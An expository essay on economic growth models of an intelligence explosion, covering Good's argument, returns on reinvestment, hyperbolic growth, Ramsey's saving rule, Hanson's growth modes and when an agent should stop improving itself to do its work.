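# Investing in Intelligence: Economic Growth Models of an Intelligence Explosion

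## The intelligence explosion as an investment problem

In an intelligence explosion, the capability of artificial intelligence grows at an accelerating rate because AI helps to improve AI. This is usually discussed as a question about whether machines can design better machines, but it is also a question about investment, because designing them takes resources that have other uses. A company with a data centre can rent its chips to customers this year, or it can use them for experiments so that next year's AI systems do more with the same chips. A society can turn its output into food and housing, or into more chips and research. In both cases, investing means giving up something now to have more intelligence later, and how much is worth giving up depends on the return from the extra intelligence.

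*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) reduces the choice between investment and consumption to a single number, h. In the model, firms produce output from computer hardware and electricity, and the AI that runs a firm's hardware divides the output. The first h units go into new hardware, and the rest go into consumption goods. A firm with a high h adds hardware quickly but delivers little for consumption in the meantime.

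### Good's argument and the quantity it lacks

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. The first version, in Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, contains many remarks about cost. Good suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably build a machine with that of a human baby, and a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton. Once people had taught this machine and shown it how it was built, they could have it design a bigger and "far more economical" successor. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than ever before. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and that the machine, though enormously expensive, would be "cheap at the price".

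In a widely quoted argument, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a chapter that later writers date to 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that people would need to make no further inventions. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the mechanism as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

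Each machine can design a better one, as Good said, without the total improvement ever becoming large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor manages an improvement of 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. The total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good left out how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection to his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it need not if new ideas become harder to find, or if some part of the research process holds up the rest.

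In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". It is how much more mental work an AI can do after putting its mental work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He quotes Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which proposes one possible value: an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Another possible assumption is that useful results rise only with the logarithm of the work put in. In that case, using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.908 units of improvement. Reinvesting that improvement raises the yield to about 6.915, and further reinvestment barely changes it.

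Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, as an illustration, though he says he is not arguing from analogy. Each neutron in the reactor can cause fissions that release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons per old one is the multiplication factor, a sort of return on investment. If it is below one, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small fraction of the neutrons come out with a delay. Had the undelayed neutrons reached 1.0006 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on its yield.

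### The terms of the decision

Economists describe returns on reinvestment in terms of stocks and flows. A *stock* is an amount at a moment, such as the chips in a data centre on 1 January. A *flow* is an amount per unit of time, such as the chips that arrive each month. Investment is a flow that adds to a stock, and depreciation (wear and obsolescence) is a flow that reduces it. Knowledge can be described the same way. Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of AI algorithms as a stock, and the improvements that researchers find in a year as the flow into it.

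A *production function* gives the output for every combination of inputs. In Szentes's model, the inputs are hardware and electricity. Hardware is an *accumulable input* because firms can set output aside to make more of it. The supply of electricity is fixed in the model, so saving can't increase it.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose a firm has AI equipment worth $100 million, earns $50 million a year, and has an elasticity of earnings with respect to equipment of 0.4. Adding 1% more equipment costs $1 million and raises earnings by 0.4%, or $200,000 a year, which is 20% of the amount invested. The *marginal return* is the extra output per year from one more unit of investment, net of depreciation. If the equipment loses 15% of its value each year, the marginal return is 5%. The average return can be very different. This firm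 earns 50 cents a year, before depreciation, for each dollar of equipment it already has, and someone who looked only at that figure would greatly overestimate the return on the next dollar.

The *discount rate* is the rate at which a decision-maker values later well-being less than present well-being. At 3% a year, well-being next year counts about 97% as much as the same amount today. A patient investor, who has a low discount rate, will accept a lower marginal return than an impatient one.

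### What "intelligence" stands for

The discussion so far leaves open what the stock consists of. Models of an intelligence explosion differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

The simplest choice is the number of AI workers. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, so buying a computer amounts to hiring a skilled worker. The economy then doubles every few months, even though no worker is smarter than a human.

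Another choice is *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Efficiency can at least be measured. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that effective compute and the number of workers are closely related, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. For this reason, Ord (2026) says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models built on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", and that no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He treats the labour version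 as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming smarter.

Good himself meant quality of thought, the ability to do what no person can. This is the hardest of the three to put in an equation because people don't agree on what intelligence is. Ord notes that even if people agreed on how to rank AI systems, it would be unclear what numbers to assign to the ranks. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly over time on the usual Elo scale. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which tracks the odds of winning, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

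It matters to an investor which of these "intelligence" refers to in the model. In one scenario Yudkowsky describes, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy does. Intelligence would then have increased a millionfold if measured by the number of workers, but very little if measured by their discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, leaving an investor who had paid for the acceleration with little to sell.

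### Three kinds of growth

Let x be the stock of intelligence, on whichever measure. The standard way to write the feedback is

dx/dt = k·x^p

where dx/dt is the rate at which x rises, k is a positive constant, and p is the elasticity of new improvement with respect to the existing stock. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that economists of AI research also use for a different quantity.) If p is 0.5, doubling the stock raises the flow of improvements by about 41%. If p is 2, doubling the stock quadruples the flow.

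Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = k·x^(p−1), and the three cases follow from the sign of p − 1.

- **p below one.** The growth rate falls as x rises, so growth fades. For p between zero and one x still rises by more each year than the year before (at p = 0.5 it grows with the square of time), but the percentage gain keeps shrinking.
- **p equal to one.** The growth rate stays at k, and x grows exponentially.
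- **p above one.** The growth rate rises with x. Growth is *hyperbolic*, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

To find that date, note that climbing a small step dx takes a time of dx/(k·x^p). Adding up the steps from the starting level x₀ to infinity gives x₀^(1−p)/((p−1)·k). Since the initial growth rate g₀ is k·x₀^(p−1), the waiting time simplifies to

t* = 1/((p−1)·g₀)

With initial growth of 50% a year (continuously compounded) and p = 1.5, this comes to four years. The stock, starting from 1, grows as follows.

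| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |

After one year the three paths are still close together and would be hard to tell apart with a noisy measure of AI capability. Three years later they are far apart. The formula also shows that p can exceed one without an explosion being near. At p = 1.02, with the same initial growth, the path takes a hundred years to reach infinity, and for decades it would look much like an ordinary exponential. Fermi's pile belongs to the middle case, because a constant multiplication factor with rounds of constant length gives exponential growth, however fast.

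The value of p also depends on the measure. Steady improvement in chess has p = 0 when measured in Elo points and p = 1 when measured in playing strength. Whether a quantity goes to infinity depends less on the measure, because its logarithm then goes to infinity too. But an infinity can still be harmless on some measures. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works between mistakes, which goes to infinity when its share of correct answers reaches 100%.

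Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The date at which the equation reaches infinity is the date by which it must have stopped describing the world, because something it omits has begun to limit growth. That could be a ceiling on intelligence, set by physics, the training data or the type of algorithm. (Good allowed for a ceiling in 1962, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.) It could also be the length of each round of improvement. A process that moves in rounds can reach infinity by a given date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before then, so the length of the rounds must shrink towards zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely, since designing a better training process takes months and designing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, and each one multiplies capability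 by the same factor, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a fast exponential.

The power law x^p is also only one possible form. Ord considers dx/dt = x·log x, under which the growth rate rises forever but x is finite on every date. The exponent p can also change as x grows. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which p exceeds one until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding, and then drops back. Measuring p above one today is therefore evidence for an explosion, but not proof of one.

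### Whether growth accelerates, and how much to invest

Good claimed both that the explosion would "unquestionably" come and that the machine would be "cheap at the price". The growth equation bears directly on only the first claim. Its constant k combines how productive research is with how much of it people pay for. If nobody pays for research, k is zero and the stock does not grow, whatever the value of p.

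For a given effort, p determines whether growth accelerates. How much effort is worth making depends on how the marginal return compares with the investor's discount rate and desire for steady consumption. Investment can therefore be worthwhile even if growth will fade, and growth can accelerate too late to justify investment. If p is 0.5, growth will eventually fade, but if the next chip returns 40% a year after depreciation, almost any investor should buy it. If p is 1.2 and growth starts at 1% a year, the equation reaches infinity after 500 years, but an investor with a 5% discount rate places almost no value on well-being that far away.

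Elasticities alone don't determine how much to invest either. If the firm with $100 million of equipment earned half as much and its elasticity stayed at 0.4, the next million dollars of equipment would bring in 10% a year but still lose 15%, so the firm should not buy it.

Acceleration is also a poor guide to how fast progress is. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress then happens every year, with no feedback that strengthens over time.

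The two questions are linked through k. High returns attract investment, which raises k, and a higher k means faster growth and, where p is above one, an earlier t*. Unlike a pile of uranium, a firm or an AI system that manages its own improvement can compare several ways to improve, buy resources where they are cheapest and work around shortages. Yudkowsky gives this as his reason for thinking the problem looks more like economics than like physics or computer science.

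## How the return on investment decides between saving and consuming

In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its output a nation should save. Few economists noticed during the Great Depression, when unemployment was the urgent problem, but since the 1960s his method has been the usual starting point for weighing consumption today against consumption in the future. In its simplest form, it requires the return on investment and two numbers that describe what people want.

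### Ramsey's rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes a society with a stock of capital K, which stands for everything that helps to produce output. The society produces F(K) a year, consumes C and invests the rest, so the stock grows at

dK/dt = F(K) − C

The problem is to choose consumption at every future date to maximize total well-being, discounted at the rate ρ. Well-being rises with consumption, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra unit falls by about θ%, where θ is the *consumption curvature*. Doubling consumption halves that value if θ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ = 2.

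Lecture notes from Reed College explain ρ as a measure of impatience and θ as the strength of people's preference for smooth consumption. For a whole society, θ also reflects a moral judgment about how much equality between generations matters. When investment pays, later generations are richer than earlier ones, so a planner with a high θ asks the earlier generations to give up less consumption.

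Ramsey's rule follows from looking at a small change of plan. Suppose the society consumes one unit less now, invests it, and consumes the proceeds a year later. With a return of i, it gives up one unit and gets back 1 + i. The later units are worth less for two reasons. They arrive a year later, which costs ρ, and they arrive when the society is richer. If consumption grows at g a year, getting richer lowers the value of each unit by θg. If i is more than ρ + θg, the change is worth making, so the original plan wasn't the best one. If i is less, the society should do the reverse and consume more now. The best plan leaves nothing to gain in either direction:

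i = ρ + θg, or equivalently g = (i − ρ)/θ

The difference i − ρ is the part of the return that remains after compensating for impatience. If it is zero, consumption should stay constant, and if it is negative, consumption should shrink. Dividing the difference by θ gives the rate at which consumption should grow. With i = 6%, ρ = 2% and θ = 2, that rate is 2% a year. With θ = 1 it is 4%, because people who mind uneven consumption over time less will consume less now to consume more later.

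The rule fixes how fast consumption grows but not where it starts. A society that starts too high eats its capital and runs out. A society that starts too low follows the rule too, but piles up capital that nobody ever consumes. To rule out the second mistake, economists add a *transversality condition*: the value of the capital stock, discounted to the present, must fall towards zero over time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks only that this value stay finite, which is too weak for the example that follows, where even a path with too much saving would pass.)

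### The saving rate when output is proportional to capital

In the simplest case, each unit of capital produces B units of output a year, however much capital there is, and capital never wears out. The return i is then always B. Ordinary capital doesn't behave like this, because each extra machine adds less output if the number of workers stays the same. AI could bring an economy closer to the simplest case if machines also did the workers' jobs.

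By Ramsey's rule, consumption grows at (B − ρ)/θ. On the best path the capital stock has to grow at the same rate, since otherwise it would either run out or pile up unused. A society that invests a share s of its output adds sB to each unit of capital, so sB must equal (B − ρ)/θ. This gives the saving rate:

s = (B − ρ)/(θB)

With a discount rate of 2%, the formulas give the following (growth rates are continuously compounded).

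| Return B | θ | Growth per year | Saving, as a share of output | Consumption, as a share of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 2 | 2% | 33% | 4% |
| 30% | 2 | 14% | 47% | 16% |
| 100% | 2 | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| 6% | 1 | 4% | 67% | 2% |
| 30% | 1 | 28% | 93% | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 98% | 98% | 2% |

When θ is 2, raising the return from 30% to 100% increases the saving rate by only about two percentage points. As B grows, ρ becomes negligible by comparison and the saving rate tends to 1/θ, which is a half when θ is 2 and a third when θ is 3. So when θ is 2, a society that earns 100% a year on its capital might still do best to consume half of its output. That return justifies consumption growth of a little under 50% a year, and investing the other half of output is enough to achieve it. Investing more would reduce consumption now to increase it in a future that will be enormously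 rich anyway.

With θ = 1, a planner with the same technology would invest nearly everything. A planner who would save 49% and one who would save 98% agree about what the machines can do, and differ only in how much they think an already rich future should count.

These figures leave out the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which can be large for computer chips. Suppose capital produces output worth 30% of its value each year and loses 10% of its value to wear. The net return is 20%, and with θ = 2 and ρ = 2%, growth should be 9%. The society must then invest an amount equal to 19% of its capital stock each year, 9% to expand the stock and 10% to replace what wears out. That is 63% of output. An investment share above 1/θ, which is 50% here, is therefore not necessarily too high.

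### When no best plan exists

With θ = 0.5, a return of 6% and the same discount rate of 2%, the formula gives a saving rate of 133%. No society can keep saving more than it produces, so this result indicates that the problem has no solution.

Whatever sensible plan a society has, such as saving a third of output every year, it can do better by first consuming nothing for a year. Its capital will be about 6% larger when the plan starts, so consumption at each stage will be 6% higher. With θ = 0.5, well-being is proportional to the square root of consumption, so it rises by about 3%. Discounting for the year's delay then lowers it by 2%, which leaves a gain of 1%. The same argument applies a year later, and every year after that, so it is always better to wait another year. But a society that always waits never consumes anything, which is the worst possible outcome.

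In general, a year's delay gains (1 − θ)B and costs ρ. A best plan exists only if

ρ > (1 − θ)B

If θ is one or more, any positive discount rate satisfies the condition. If θ is below one, the condition puts a ceiling on the return. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Economic Growth* describes this ceiling as an upper bound on productivity, above which the planner could reach infinite well-being and the problem is "not well-defined". With ρ = 2%, the ceiling is 4% if θ = 0.5 and 20% if θ = 0.9. The model can therefore have a solution at ordinary returns but none, with the same θ, at the returns people imagine for AI.

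These results don't justify investing everything. The difficulty comes from assuming that the return stays at B forever, however large the stock becomes, and that there is always a later date to wait for. The encyclopedia gives an even simpler case, which it credits to the mathematician David Gale. An endless series of generations must share a cake that never spoils, and nobody discounts the future. Since each extra slice is worth less than the one before, equal slices would be best, but dividing one cake equally among infinitely many generations leaves each with nothing.

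### Consuming out of income and consuming out of wealth

The last two columns of the table give different impressions of thrift. For θ = 2, when the return rises from 6% to 100%, the share of output that the society saves rises from 33% to 49%, but its consumption also rises, from 4% of its capital to 51%. Both can rise because the same capital produces almost seventeen times as much output, and the society consumes part of the gain immediately.

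As a share of capital, consumption in the linear case is

C/K = (ρ + (θ − 1)B)/θ

When θ = 1, the terms in B cancel and people consume ρ times the stock, 2% here, whatever the return. A higher return gives people a reason to consume less now, because each unit invested earns more, but also a reason to consume more now, because it makes them richer over their whole future. These two effects cancel when θ = 1. The effect of being richer is stronger when θ is above one, so the share of wealth that people consume rises with the return, whereas it falls as the return rises if θ is below one.

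A strong wish for steady consumption therefore reduces investment, but it doesn't prevent growth from accelerating. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers machines that can do all work and whose productivity grows at a constant percentage rate, so that the return on capital rises without limit. Saving may rise or fall as this happens, but by Ramsey's rule, if θ is 10, each extra ten percentage points of return still add one point to consumption growth. Growth keeps rising with the return unless θ increases without bound, and fast enough, as people become richer.

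Saving also depends on who owns the machines, since real economies have no single planner. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly from wages save less than people who live mainly from capital. Automation that shifts income from wages to capital would then raise saving, even if nobody's ρ or θ changed. They also cite models in which retirees with high discount rates hold most of the capital, so the same shift would lower saving.

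### News of high returns

So far the high return has been available from the start. Suppose instead that the return is 6% today, and everyone learns it will jump to 30% on a known future date and stay there. This is roughly the position of a society that is confident very productive AI is coming.

To find the effect on saving today, we can work backwards from that date. With θ = 2 and ρ = 2%, the society will consume 16% of its capital a year once the return has risen. Until then, consumption grows by only 2% a year under Ramsey's rule, because the return is still 6%. Consumption also can't jump when the return rises, since people who foresaw a jump would have consumed some of the extra earlier. Only one level of consumption today satisfies these conditions.

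| When the return rises from 6% to 30% | Saving today, as a share of output |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 33% |
| In 30 years | 14% |
| In 20 years | −1% |
| In 10 years | −34% |
| Now | 47% |

News of a better future technology lowers saving today, and lowers it more the sooner the technology is due. With ten years' notice, the society would consume more than it produces and use up nearly two-fifths of its capital before the technology arrived. Saving then jumps to 47%. The news makes people richer without raising the return on what they invest this year, so it has only a wealth effect. At θ = 1 the news would change nothing until the technology arrived, and for θ below one it would raise saving immediately.

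The numbers in the table are more extreme than anything likely to happen. In the model, people can turn capital back into consumer goods. Nobody can do this with a data centre, so society's total saving could hardly fall far below zero. Instead, people would compete to borrow, and interest rates would rise. The model also applies the 30% return to all capital, including old machines. If the new technology made those machines worthless, their owners would not feel richer. Workers who expect AI to take over their jobs also have a reason to save more.

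In the table, investment today does not affect when the return rises. The expectation that AI will make everyone rich alone gives a society with θ above one a reason to consume more beforehand. But if research spending brings the date forward, the earlier arrival is part of the return on that spending, so research may be well worth funding even while other kinds of saving fall.

### What is known about θ and ρ

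The values of θ and ρ are hard to determine, partly because economists use the same letters for how people behave and for how they ought to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three pairs of values that climate economists chose as ethical parameters, and calculates the saving rate each pair implies at a return of 5%. William Cline in 1992 used θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0, which gives 67%. William Nordhaus in 1994 used θ = 1 and ρ = 3%, which gives 40%. Nicholas Stern in 2007 used θ = 1 and ρ = 0.1%, which gives 98%.

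The economist Partha Dasgupta, who wrote the encyclopedia article, calls the last figure "outlandish". He had made the same complaint in the debate over Stern's review of climate policy, where he assumed a 4% return and calculated a saving rate of 97.5%, as quoted by Econlib. Smith, in *Saving the World but Saving Too Much?*, objects that such figures come from models that are too simple. She finds that a discount rate close to zero leads to saving rates far below 100% in standard growth theory and in Nordhaus's climate model, DICE.

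This is because returns diminish in those models. Suppose the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 0.3, equipment loses 5% of its value a year, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have Stern's values. Under the rule, society then accumulates capital until the return before depreciation has fallen to 7.1%, which happens when the capital stock equals about 4.2 years' output. Replacing and expanding that stock takes 7% of its value each year, or about 30% of output. Smith's objection is a good defence of Stern for the economy as it is, but it would be much weaker if AI removed the diminishing returns, because Stern's values really would then imply investing nearly everything.

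The moral argument over ρ goes back to Ramsey, who thought it "ethically indefensible" to count later well-being for less and left discounting out of his main result. In the linear case with ρ = 0 and θ above one, the saving rate is 1/θ at any return. In 1965, however, the economist Peter Diamond proved that no way of ranking endless streams of well-being can treat all generations equally and also meet two mild conditions: similar streams get similar scores, and a stream scores higher if it is better for one generation and worse for none. Even people who reject impatience usually accept a small ρ to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

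Observing how people save at ordinary returns doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the return on capital is 5% and consumption per person grows by 2% a year. Ramsey's rule then gives 5% = ρ + θ × 2%, which is one equation with two unknowns. Each row below satisfies it.

| θ | ρ | Saving at B = 5% | Saving at B = 30% | Saving at B = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 40% | 90% | 97% |
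| 2 | 1% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three societies behave identically while the return stays at 5%, so economists could not distinguish them using data from that period. At a return of 100%, one invests 97% of its output and another 40%. The patient society, which has a discount rate of zero, invests the least. To distinguish the societies, economists would have to observe how saving responds when the return changes, and even then the results might not apply to returns far above any that whole economies have had.

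### Hanson's two modes of growth

Ramsey's rule says what a single planner should do. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, uses the same equation to describe what savers in a market will do, and asks what it would take for growth to become explosive. In this report's letters, savers supply capital only if they get a return of

i = ρ + θg

He sets ρ at 3% and θ at 1, and gives evolutionary reasons for both. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so a resource for the child a generation from now should be worth half as much as the same resource for the parent today. Halving once per 23-year generation is a discount rate of about 3% a year.

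Projects that need capital make up the other side of the market. Investors fund the best ones first, so the return on the last project funded falls as a society invests more. The return that savers require rises with the amount invested, and the market return is where the two curves cross.

The savers' curve is nearly flat at first and then almost vertical. With Hanson's values and a population that grows by 1.4% a year, as it did when he wrote, savers who keep the whole return on their investments will save half of their income at a return of 3.2% and 68% at a return of 5%. To save 90%, they need a return of 16%, and to save 99%, they need 160%.

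This gives the economy two modes. While technology is poor, the curves cross on the flat part, so better projects mostly lead people to save more and the return hardly changes. Once projects are good enough, the curves cross on the steep part, where people already save nearly all they are willing to. Further improvements then raise the return, and with it growth, which can become very fast.

Hanson adds that investors may not receive all the benefits of a project, since others can copy what they learn. If they receive a share q of the total return, fast growth requires a saving rate close to q/θ. By Hanson's equations, savers move towards this rate on their own as the return rises, just as saving tends to 1/θ in Ramsey's linear case. The fast mode is therefore less fragile than it sounds when Hanson describes a careful balance, or when Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological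 singularity*, concludes that it needs fine-tuning.

A more serious weakness is that the shape of the curve depends on θ being close to one. The curve rises as Hanson draws it only if ρ is larger than θ times the population growth rate. (His appendix reverses this inequality.) With θ = 1, ρ is 3% and the threshold is 1.4%, so the condition holds. But θ = 2 and ρ = 1% fit his 1995 figures equally well, and they put the threshold at 2.8%, so the condition fails. Saving would then start at 68% at a return of 5% and fall towards 50% as the return rose. Fast growth would still be possible, but the two modes would differ from his.

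Hanson also estimates where the world has been on the curve, putting saving relative to q at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Extending the trend gives nearly 100% around 2150. In a commentary published with Hanson's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the trend rests on only three data points without the very crude figure for 1750. He also suggested that people might save more because saving had become safer. Hanson replied that he didn't dispute the criticism and had offered the figures mainly to show roughly where the economy had been.

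The extrapolation is weaker still because Hanson infers these saving rates from growth instead of observing how much people saved. He divides the growth rate of total consumption by the return that savers should have required, which for 1995 is 3.4% divided by 5%, or 68%. If growth had stayed constant, so would the saving rate, and there would be no trend to extend. The date of 2150 therefore assumes that growth keeps accelerating and can't be evidence that it will. If population growth returned to its 1905 rate of 0.9%, with everything else as in 1995, the inferred saving rate would drop from 68% to 58%.

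### Races that use up high returns

Hanson's account of races depends much less on those numbers. He thinks competition keeps the average return low and growth slow in the slow mode, even if some projects are far better than the last one funded, because nobody owns the long-term right to undertake a project.

A product might return 5% a year if a company developed it now and 20% if the company waited ten years for the technology and the market to mature. If the market return is 5%, a company that waits will lose the product to a rival. Somebody therefore develops it now, and the extra value from waiting is lost. Companies can also use up the value by spending more to win. Hanson's example is Microsoft, whose control of PC operating systems gave it many very profitable investments. Companies had earlier competed openly for that control, and they tried harder because they foresaw the later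 profits. He argues that, counting the whole race, investors as a group could expect about the market return.

A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may therefore have no effect on growth if people see it coming. To raise the market return, it has to improve the worst project that anyone still funds, so it must be useful almost everywhere. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet met this condition. Bostrom thought that superintelligence combined with nanotechnology would have a wide enough range of uses. Hanson agreed that the range could be very wide, but was more sceptical that early breakthroughs would quickly lead to advanced ones.

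By this argument, an ordinary return on the AI industry's spending would be a poor measure of how productive the technology is. If several companies all expect the winner to earn enormous profits, they may spend so much competing that on average they earn no more than the market rate. The argument is weakest where a leader can keep an advantage it didn't have to compete for, or where rivals didn't anticipate the profits.

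## When one agent or firm should improve itself and when it should put its ability to use

The society in Ramsey's problem invests and consumes at the same time because people want steady consumption. An AI system that pursues a goal, or a company that maximizes profit, may not care about steadiness. If twice the output is always worth twice as much, θ is zero, and the best plan is usually to put all effort into improving first and then all of it into using the improved ability. Control theorists call such all-or-nothing plans "bang-bang", as a commenter points out on *Toy problem*, an online post about this choice.

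An agent with a fixed number of days should improve itself first and work afterward. If it plans to work today and improve tomorrow, swapping the two days leaves it with the same capability at the end, but it produces more because it works after improving.

### Stopping before a deadline

Let A be the agent's capability, measured by what it produces in a year of work. While it improves itself, it produces nothing and A grows at rate g. If τ years remain before the deadline T, an agent that starts work now will produce Aτ. Suppose it improves for a short extra time dt first. It loses A·dt of output but gains gA·dt of capability, which adds gAτ·dt to its output by the deadline. The gain is larger as long as gτ is more than one, so the agent should stop improving when the time left is

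τ = 1/g

That is five years before the deadline at 20% a year (continuously compounded), and one year before it at 100%. An improvement takes 1/g to make up for the work it displaced, so an agent that starts with less time than that should never improve itself. In *Toy problem*, an agent that can raise its capacity by 1% a day and has 100 days should get to work immediately, because an improvement would need about 100.5 days to do so.

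An agent that has 20 years and can increase its capability by 20% a year, compounded continuously, should improve for the first 15 years, which multiplies its capability by 20. In the last five years it then produces as much as it would have produced in 100 years at its original capability. Moderate mistakes in timing still leave most of that output. Ending improvement ten years before the deadline yields 74 years' worth of original output, and ending it two and a half years before yields 83. An agent that leaves itself only one year to produce gets 45.

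No single share of time spent on improvement is right in general, although *Toy problem* suggests 80–90% for most situations. At 20% growth, the working phase lasts five years whether the agent has six years in total or sixty, so improvement takes one year in the first case and 55 in the second.

If the growth rate changes over time, g is the rate at the moment of stopping. For example, an agent that starts from nothing and adds one unit of capability a day has a growth rate of 1/t after t days. Its payback period therefore equals the time it has already spent improving, so it should stop improving halfway through its total time. This is the case p = 0 of the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p. If p = 0.5, an agent that starts from almost nothing should spend two-thirds of its time improving.

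### Stopping without a deadline

An agent that will work forever and discounts later output at rate ρ values a constant output of A a year at A/ρ. If it spends a short extra time dt improving itself, it gives up A·dt of output but adds gA·dt/ρ to the value of its later output, where g is the growth rate of A while it improves. The agent should therefore keep improving while g is above ρ and stop when g falls to ρ.

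Suppose growth starts at 40% a year and halves with each doubling of capability, and ρ is 5%. The last column below gives the present value of stopping at each point, as a multiple of the value of starting work immediately.

| Doublings | Capability | Growth rate | Years elapsed | Present value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 7.5 | 2.7 |
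| 3 | 8 | 5% | 17.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.5% | 37.5 | 2.5 |

The agent should spend 17.5 years on nothing but self-improvement and stop after three doublings, even though its growth rate falls from the first day. If its growth rate stayed above 5% forever, it would have no best time to stop, just as the society with θ = 0.5 has none.

*The Math of When to Self-Improve*, another online post, notes that people also learn while they work. Its example is a software developer who can either upgrade tools or write software to sell. Without a deadline, learning on the job doesn't change when the developer should stop self-improving, as long as ability grows at work at a constant rate below ρ. Learning makes the developer's working life more valuable, but self-improvement still raises that value at rate g and delay still lowers it at rate ρ. With a deadline, the developer should stop earlier if work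 also builds ability. For example, if ability grows by 20% a year in full-time improvement and 10% a year at work, the developer should switch to work 6.9 years before the deadline instead of five.

### When growth accelerates

Under hyperbolic growth the payback period keeps shrinking, so the agent can keep improving itself until very late before starting its work. For example, when p = 1.5, capability initially grows at 50% a year and reaches infinity after four years. If the deadline is at three years, the agent should stop improving itself after two years, at four times its original capability. If the deadline is at 3.9 years, it should stop about five weeks before the end, at 400 times its original capability.

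Without a deadline, comparing today's growth rate with the discount rate ρ can give the wrong answer. Suppose p is 1.5, growth starts at 4% a year, ρ is 5%, and capability can rise a hundredfold before it hits a ceiling. Because growth starts below ρ, an agent following this simple rule would start work now instead of improving itself. But if it improved itself first, it would reach the ceiling in 45 years, and starting work then would be worth more than ten times as much, even after discounting. The agent has to compare whole plans, including the later years when growth is faster.

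If capability can grow at most a thousandfold, growth that starts at 1% a year with p = 1.2, as in the earlier example, is still too slow to wait for. Without that limit, capability would reach infinity, and an agent with a linear payoff would wait for it at any discount rate.

### Uncertain deadlines and rivals

If an agent doesn't know when its time will end, but the chance is the same every year, say δ, it should add δ to its discount rate ρ and stop improving itself when growth falls to ρ + δ. In the table above, a 5% yearly chance of shutdown would make the agent stop after two doublings (7.5 years) instead of three (17.5 years). A commenter on *Toy problem* says that the computer players in Freeciv, a strategy game, also handle an unknown end date by discounting.

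Firms seem to apply something like this. A commenter on *The Math of When to Self-Improve* says most firms want improvements to pay for themselves within three to five years, because later years are uncertain. That means a return of 20–33% a year, far above ordinary interest rates.

Uncertainty about the deadline can also make it better to keep improving for longer. Suppose capability grows by 20% a year and the deadline is equally likely to come after 10 or 20 years. If the agent knew the deadline would come at the average date, after 15 years, it should stop improving after 10. With the uncertain deadline, it should keep improving for 15 years, even though it then has an even chance of producing nothing. Its expected output is 50 times its original annual output, compared with 37 times if it stops after 10 years. An agent with a positive θ would be much less willing to take that risk.

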